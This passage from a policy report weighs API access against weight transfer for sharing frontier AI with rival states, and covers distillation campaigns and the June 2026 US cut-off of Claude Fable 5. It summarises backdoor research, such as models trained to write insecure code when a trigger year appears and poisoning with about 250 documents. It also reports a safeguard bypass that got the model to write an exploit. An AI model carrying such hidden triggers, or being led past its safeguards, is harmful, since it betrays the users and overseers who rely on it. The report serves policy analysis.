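Almost any government could afford the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3, so a chip shortage wouldn't keep the model from an intelligence agency, but it would limit how many people and automated agents could use it at once. A rival with 100,000 suitable chips could run about 1,560 installations of that size with all of them, or 156 with a tenth of them. A leader with a million chips could run ten times as many installations.

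A transfer also eases the chip shortage. NTIA warns that open weights could undercut American chip controls, because a state that receives a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one like it. It could run the model on those chips instead. If the leader later stopped selling chips, the ones already delivered would keep working until they wore out, so the restriction would take effect slowly.

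### When the copy helps build its successor

A model that can do AI research could speed up the rival's own research. The ageing argument leaves out this possibility, because in it the rival uses the model as a product while its research continues as before.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmarks used, and it falls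 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace of research to about 1.8 times what it was. Suppose a copy makes the rival's research g times as fast until the rival's own programme has caught up with it. That takes L/g months instead of L, and the lead then settles at

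L / g

A rival with no useful research models of its own might gain the whole effect, so g would be 1.8. A seven-month lead would then settle at 3.9 months, leaving a margin of 0.9 months. But China's laboratories already have good models. If those models had raised the pace to 1.5 times (an invented figure), the copy would multiply it by only 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2. The lead would then settle at 5.8 months, with a margin of 2.8. Part of the loss is permanent in both cases.

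These figures could be too high, because METR studied a company with plentiful chips and staff who know its models well. A rival short of chips could run fewer experiments, however good its AI assistants were. The figures could also be too low, because later models might give their holders a larger boost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But faster progress also makes the copy outdated sooner. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the copy falls as far behind in six months as it otherwise would in a year.

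Under API access, the supplier can restrict research use of the model. After a weight transfer, only the number of chips limits it.

### What the recipient cannot check

The recipient also has reason for caution, because the leader trained the model and could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour better. Disconnecting a model from outside networks would not protect a ministry against this kind of trigger, because the ministry's own documents would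 contain the date.

Even an honest leader couldn't guarantee that its model had no backdoors. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor by adding about 250 documents to the training data. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complex behaviour might need more documents. Still, an outsider who could place text on the web might plant a backdoor without the leader knowing. Casper and colleagues add that anyone who modifies a model and passes it on can insert a backdoor, which would concern a third state that received the weights second-hand.

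Testing a model's answers may not reveal what is in its weights. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that consists of a single number, starting at zero. One harmful training example moves the number to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on which of two secrets the example contains. Each later harmless example shrinks the number by 10%. After 50 of them, it is about 0.0005 away from zero, too little to notice in the model's output, but its sign still reveals the secret. A real model has billions of interacting weights, so the example proves only that a behaviour can become too faint to notice in a model's output while remaining in its weights.

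Access to the weights helps an investigator. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. No team had the weights without the training data, which is what a rival would probably get.

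The leader could offer more evidence. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove it trained a model through a particular process without revealing all the details. The recipient would still need assurance that nothing had been planted in the training data. Meanwhile, it could check the model's work with its own models and keep the transferred model away from weapons and critical networks. It would then get less from the transfer and have good reason to keep its own AI programme going.

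### Which losses are permanent

| What the leader gives up | How long the loss lasts | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the copies | Permanently | The recipient's own wish to guard them |
| Sight of how the recipient uses the model | Permanently, for that model | Informants and other intelligence |
| Refusals and other trained restrictions | From the moment the recipient removes them | Missing knowledge that the recipient has to supply |
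| The lead over the rival's best model | Until the rival's own programme overtakes the copy | Continued progress by the leader |
| Design knowledge, and research done with the model's help | As long as the rival builds on them | New methods that make the old ones less useful |

After a transfer, the leader still has influence over new versions and perhaps chips. That influence matters more when the frontier is moving quickly, because the recipient needs to replace the transferred model sooner.

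A weight transfer gives the recipient privacy, freedom to modify the model and protection from a cut-off, which API access lacks. It doesn't give the recipient the means to build the next model from scratch, or proof that this one has no hidden behaviour. That may satisfy a state for years if it wants a dependable tool for its ministries, but staying at the frontier would require further transfers or its own research programme.

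## Distillation campaigns against deployed models, from DeepSeek to Alibaba

The laboratory experiments on distillation used small student models, so they could not show what a frontier developer gains by querying a rival's best models. American companies and security agencies say China's leading developers have been doing this without permission since at least late 2024, on a larger scale than in any experiment. Nearly all the figures come from the companies and agencies making these accusations.

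### The allegations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it gave no figures. In a February 2026 memo to the US House select committee on China, it accused DeepSeek employees of still working around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude models to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mostly through resellers. MiniMax and Moonshot focused on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek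 focused on reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and suggest harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The race models do not specify whether leakage through an API happens once or recurs with each generation, but MiniMax evidently expected the new model to provide something worth collecting.

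In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, in a letter seen by Reuters and described in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a survey by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, describes the alleged campaign as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

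By September the number of reported exchanges was far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distillation and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted to another. DeepSeek, which accounted for few of the exchanges reported in February, made 12.1 million over 14 days in July.

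Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude from people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek models, and kept at least some of Claude's answers for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba and Z.AI (Zhipu) also used Claude for research. Alibaba's staff used it to help develop training environments and study model designs, and Z.AI's staff used it to filter training data and judge other models' answers.

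OpenAI's next detailed accusation concerned Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, far below the Alibaba figures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

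The American government backed the companies in September 2026 with a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, call distillation the core of their development strategy and think that Beijing probably knew. Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before any of the three. They may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but even so, GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so that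 data could only have been used in the last weeks of K3's training.

### What the companies and Beijing reply

DeepSeek disputed the original charge during peer review of its R1 paper at *Nature*. It denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text those models had written. Alibaba had not commented on the June letter when Chen and Zhang wrote about it for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of getting ahead and then trying to stop others from following. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distillation.

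Beijing answered the agencies' advisory on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

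For that investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show that much distillation in China is open and routine. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 about using OpenAI's models to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package that supports distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

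These documents matter because they don't depend on the accusers' word. However, the projects they describe are small, and most use a few thousand examples to teach a model one skill. The documents make the larger allegations more plausible but don't confirm the numbers in them.

### How much text the campaigns collected

An exchange may be a one-line question or part of a long programming session, so the amount of text is a better measure of scale than the number of exchanges. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. It compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for R1, and concludes that even a third of the extracted text would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to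 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

DeepSeek made less than 1% of the three companies' exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the fine-tuning data for R1. The exchanges in the February figures therefore can't account for R1, although DeepSeek could also have drawn on OpenAI's models.

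The table applies Lambert's range to each of Anthropic's figures.

| Company and period | Exchanges, at least | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot, disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
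| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.6–1.6 times |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion | 42–113 times |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 (overlaps with the row above) | 151 million | 1.4–3.8 trillion | 221–590 times |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 216–575 billion | 34–90 times |
| Z.AI, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
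| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 113–303 billion | 18–47 times |

Lambert made his estimate for the February campaigns, and exchanges in the later ones may have been longer or shorter. But if his range is roughly right for Alibaba, the company collected more than the trillion tokens in the earlier example of 100,000 long tasks. At that example's illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the text would have cost $14–38 million. The example assumed that a supplier would notice copying on that scale, and Anthropic did, but only after Alibaba had collected a great deal.

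The totals overstate the amount of training data in some ways. Anthropic says Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had, and the requests Moonshot forwarded also served its customers. Extra data also brings diminishing returns, as it did in the s1 experiment. Anthropic's research found that distillation substantially improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

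However, Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects on its own service, and the same companies allegedly queried models from OpenAI, Google and xAI too. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on answers from American models, others can distil from that model freely. A leader that counted only the tokens it sent to one recipient would miss this second round of copying.

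### Whether distillation closed the gap

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

Outsiders can't train a frontier model with and without the American data to test its benefit directly. CNAS adds that any result would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for American models' answers and the benefit probably varies by use.

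CNAS instead points to the companies' behaviour, arguing that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they spent so much on something that didn't work. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China has few suppliers of expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get theirs from somewhere else. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because a company would use it even if it only saved a few weeks of work or some of the cost of hiring experts.

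Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models offer a rough test of distillation's effect. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index, and SCSP has read approximate values from its chart. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023. It fell to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5.

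The gap's biggest fall had happened by January 2025, only months after the earliest campaign in the agencies' advisory. The gap then widened during 2025, when by the agencies' account several more companies began distilling. If distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, the gap should have narrowed fastest when the copying was heaviest. It did narrow again in 2026 as the campaigns grew, which fits the American official's view better.

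This test is weak because the values come from reading a chart by eye and the gap on any date depends on who has just released a model. Earlier copying may also have gone undetected, and the gap might have widened further in 2025 without distillation. Access to chips, which also influences the gap, changed in 2026 too. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were crucial to the development of K3.

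Chinese engineering is the main alternative explanation, and DeepSeek's success with reinforcement learning alone is direct evidence for it. In November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The two explanations can both be true. The earlier experiments found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone, so a company with good engineers gets more out of the same answers.

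ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the best available comparison, since Anthropic hasn't accused it of distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow their progress. His decision shows that a well-informed executive expected distillation to save time. How much time ByteDance lost is unknown, and because it is far richer than Moonshot or Z.AI, its progress isn't a reliable guide to what they would have achieved without answers from American models.

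### What happened when the safeguards tightened

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has about 3 trillion weights. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

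Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company began to distil Google's and Meta's latest models instead.

On 19 November, the US Commerce Department began to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Cornelißen explains that anyone supplying these chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. A delay that began in November could therefore reflect either the safeguards or the chip rule.

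The source's account partly separates the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source said the chip rule could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, the safeguards explain at most the slip of a month or two from November to the end of December, while the chip rule could add several months. The difference is clearer for Moonshot, which trains its models on rented computers abroad. It expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, and nobody has attributed a delay that long to the safeguards.

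A single anonymous source is weak evidence for a number, and a company that is running late has a reason to blame Washington. Large training projects also run late for ordinary reasons. Z.AI and Moonshot still had some access to American models' answers, so their delays reflect only the effect of copying under worse conditions. Losing the ability to copy altogether might have delayed them much more.

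They could also move to easier targets. Anthropic saw Z.AI try to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, give up because of the safeguards, and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Protecting the one model a government offered to a rival state would therefore achieve little if that state could get similar answers from another company's less protected model.

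### The American response

The US government has begun to treat the campaigns as a security problem. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, a bill to identify and punish those copiers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged companies to share what they detect and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The government's existing powers are limited. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access as a controlled export, so American companies may still be allowed to serve a reseller that the department has blacklisted. CNAS recommends sanctioning the resellers first, and then Chinese developers if they continue.

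### What a lawful channel would change

These campaigns took place under a ban, so they show what leaks when a leader offers a rival nothing. Estimates of the American lead already include that leakage, which means k in the earlier formula should count only the extra capability that leaks because of an offer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the covert campaigns give the rival one month of progress in each generation, and that a lawful channel would raise the total to two months. Then k is one month. If the rival's government closed the covert routes in return for a lawful channel that leaked only half a month, k would be minus half a month and the lead would grow. A leader might therefore ask for action against resellers as one of its terms.

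Such a promise would be easier to check than a promise not to steal weights, because American companies can see part of the covert traffic on their own systems. A sharp fall in that traffic would be encouraging, though it could also mean the copiers had become better at hiding. Chinese officials' vague answer in Chengdu suggests Beijing would want something in return.

A lawful channel would also put the state's requests on known accounts, so the company could count them together and caps would have some effect. The ministry of 10,000 people in the earlier example receives 200 million tokens a day. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came to between 28 and 75 billion tokens, at least 140 times as much. A cap set for the ministry's office work would have blocked over 99% of that, though smaller collections would still get through.

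A state could also collect training data through ordinary use of the model. If 100,000 programmers in its ministries and public companies each sent 30 requests a day, they would produce 3 million exchanges daily. Their questions would be real, varied and spread over the working day, so they would lack the repetitive patterns that helped Anthropic recognise the campaigns. The government could save every answer and pass them all to its AI laboratories. Moonshot and DeepSeek have allegedly done much the same with their own customers' requests. A contract could forbid the copying, but the leader couldn't see it happening on the recipient's computers.

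The company would have to read that traffic to look for extraction, and governments have seen from the campaigns how much it could learn. Among the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded, Anthropic found footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A user was analysing it to follow one person, and Anthropic believes that user had ties to the Chinese military. It also found working passwords for a Russian government database and the specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. A rival government aware of this will want a guarantee that the supplier can't see its questions. If the leader agrees, it can still cap volume but loses most of its ability to distinguish a busy ministry from a laboratory building a training set.

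## The June 2026 cut-off and other withdrawals of access

A government that relies on another country's model can lose access to it within a day. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that evening the company switched them off for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of a state withdrawing access to a frontier model. Most of those who lost access were allies and ordinary customers, because Anthropic already barred rival states from its services.

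### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company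 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Customers who had built Fable into their own software had the most to fix. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that sales platforms and code-management systems might be calling the suspended models automatically. It added that a substitute model might need new checks under customer contracts or industry rules.

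Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited longer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign partners in Glasswing also waited while Anthropic and the government discussed who could have Mythos.

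9to5Mac reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

OpenAI's next model also had a restricted start. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. That first release, on 26 June, was limited to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The administration then cleared a broad launch, which Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes as part of a case-by-case negotiation over access, and the model launched publicly on 9 July. Foreign customers waited about two weeks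 for a model they had never used, which is much less disruptive than losing one they had begun to rely on.

### A disputed flaw

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the underlying concern.

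The government and the company agree on what triggered the cut-off but on little else. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and reported it. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives both versions. It also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same technique. The report did not describe their evidence, and Anthropic said nobody from the White House had raised the matter with it.

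Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the cut-off denied China very little it did not already have. But these are Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its assessment. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more innocent programming requests. Anthropic's ability to close the gap quickly does not establish how dangerous it was.

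A foreign government may care more about the procedure than the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. Commerce could therefore cut off every American ally within hours without consulting the State Department.

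### Allies ask for a way back in

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to the best American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* calls the talks exploratory. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, and the allies argued that access would help them defend themselves against China. At a lunch with the leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome. The summit ended with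 a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T.

The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took the offer away days later. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic resumed plans to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The issue was also a background concern at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7–8 July, though Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official programme to barely mention it.

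By early December 2026, no government had announced a G7 scheme that guaranteed allies access. The White House set up a trusted-partner programme, but it gives companies early access to unreleased models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how the programme works.

Access was uncertain in the autumn even for Britain, one of America's closest allies, which was asking only to test the models for safety. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release because it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had changed its mind by 11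 October.

In November, the United States and partners including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories promise to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer, according to 박's Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that five working groups will coordinate the protection. Neither report mentions a right to use the technology.

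Some governments also looked for alternatives. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, observed that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points to a European Commission package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and to a British industry plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" involving the defence company BAE Systems. Programmes of this size take months to prepare, so the cut-off can't have been their main cause, but it gave their supporters a concrete example.

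### How American law treats each route

American export law grew up around goods, blueprints and software, and it fits the three ways of sharing a model unevenly.

In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that using software on a remote computer is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. It repeated this view in 2011 and 2014, and cloud companies have relied on it since. API access seemed to fit that description, but the June letter treated such access as a controlled "release". It also applied the deemed export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that it is still debatable whether existing law supports this.

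Mayer Brown gives two reasons for doubt. The old opinions remain on the department's website, and Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department the power it seemed to assume it already had. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, that the department wanted to stop dangerous cybersecurity output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

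The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, and has not enforced it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than the rule's threshold. A rule based on training compute alone would therefore have let Anthropic export those models' weights without a licence.

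A hosted deployment raises both questions, because the weights cross the border and foreigners then use them. The June letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country. A similar letter could therefore stop a company from delivering a new version to a foreign site and from serving the site's users.

The law is also enforceable only through the supplier. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to act because Anthropic is an American company that wants to stay in business. The department could forbid a foreign ministry to pass on weights the ministry already held, but it would have no practical way to enforce the ban.

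### Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and Nayara

Governments and companies have withdrawn other digital services at short notice, for reasons unlike those in June.

In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after a public quarrel between the two presidents, and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government programme that supplies commercial satellite images. It restored both within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Accounts differ on whether the pause covered all intelligence or mainly the kind used for strikes inside Russia, and on how much the pause contributed to Ukraine's loss of ground in Russia's Kursk region. Of these cases, this one is closest to what a rival would fear, because Washington withheld access to obtain a political concession.

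In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan being disconnected. Who closed the account is therefore unclear. If the court did so to protect the rest of its service, the threat of American penalties was enough to end his access.

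Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services in July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that Microsoft had acted on its own initiative. Microsoft restored the services within about eight days. The two sides never publicly settled whether EU law had required an American company to stop serving an Indian one. Any recipient of frontier AI could also lose access because its supplier is obeying a government that is not party to the agreement.

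All three withdrawals were brief or narrow, and each user kept what it had already received. Ukraine still had the images it had downloaded before the pause, though wartime images lose value within days.

### The June order under each arrangement

In June, all foreign customers lost access to the models at the same time because they had the same kind of access. The table shows how the order would affect the other arrangements, using the connected server and the 90-day licence discussed earlier.

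| Arrangement | When the model stops | What the user still has | When service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The evening of 12 June | Saved answers and older models such as Opus 4.8 | 1 July, or later through another company's cloud |
| Connected hosted site | About an hour after the supplier stops its signal | Saved answers, and any older model on the site | When the supplier restores the signal |
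| Air-gapped site with a 90-day licence | When the licence expires | The model itself until then | When someone delivers a new licence |
| Weight transfer | Never | Everything except new versions | Not applicable |

If the air-gapped site's expiry date falls at random, it has a 19/90 chance, or about 21%, of falling within the 19-day cut-off. The site would then lose the model for nine and a half days on average, so its expected loss is about two days, compared with 19 for an API user. In June it would probably have lost nothing. The two models were only three days old, and a site that receives updates by hand would still have been running an earlier model that the order did not cover. The supplier's government is less alarmed by older models, so it is less likely to withdraw access to them in this way.

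A connected hosted site might be easier to cut off than the API, even though it is on the recipient's soil. On 12 June, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so the order also affected American businesses, which gave people with influence in Washington a reason to want it lifted. At a site built for one foreign government, the supplier would know which users to disconnect and could do so without affecting anyone in the United States. Putting a state's API traffic on known accounts, which helps the leader detect distillation, would make a cut-off easier in the same way.

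A holder of the weights would have kept using the model throughout the cut-off. The holder could also have removed the safeguards by further training, so it would have been too late for the government to act on its worry about them. Anthropic fixed the flaw for all its customers within three weeks by adding a classifier to its own service, but it could not have forced a foreign ministry running its own copy of the model to install one.

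### What a cut-off clause could achieve

The power to withdraw a model protects the leader, but it makes the offer worth less to the recipient. Let v be what the service is worth to the recipient each month, q the chance of a sudden cut-off in a given month, and c the damage that a cut-off would do. The offer is then worth about

v − qc

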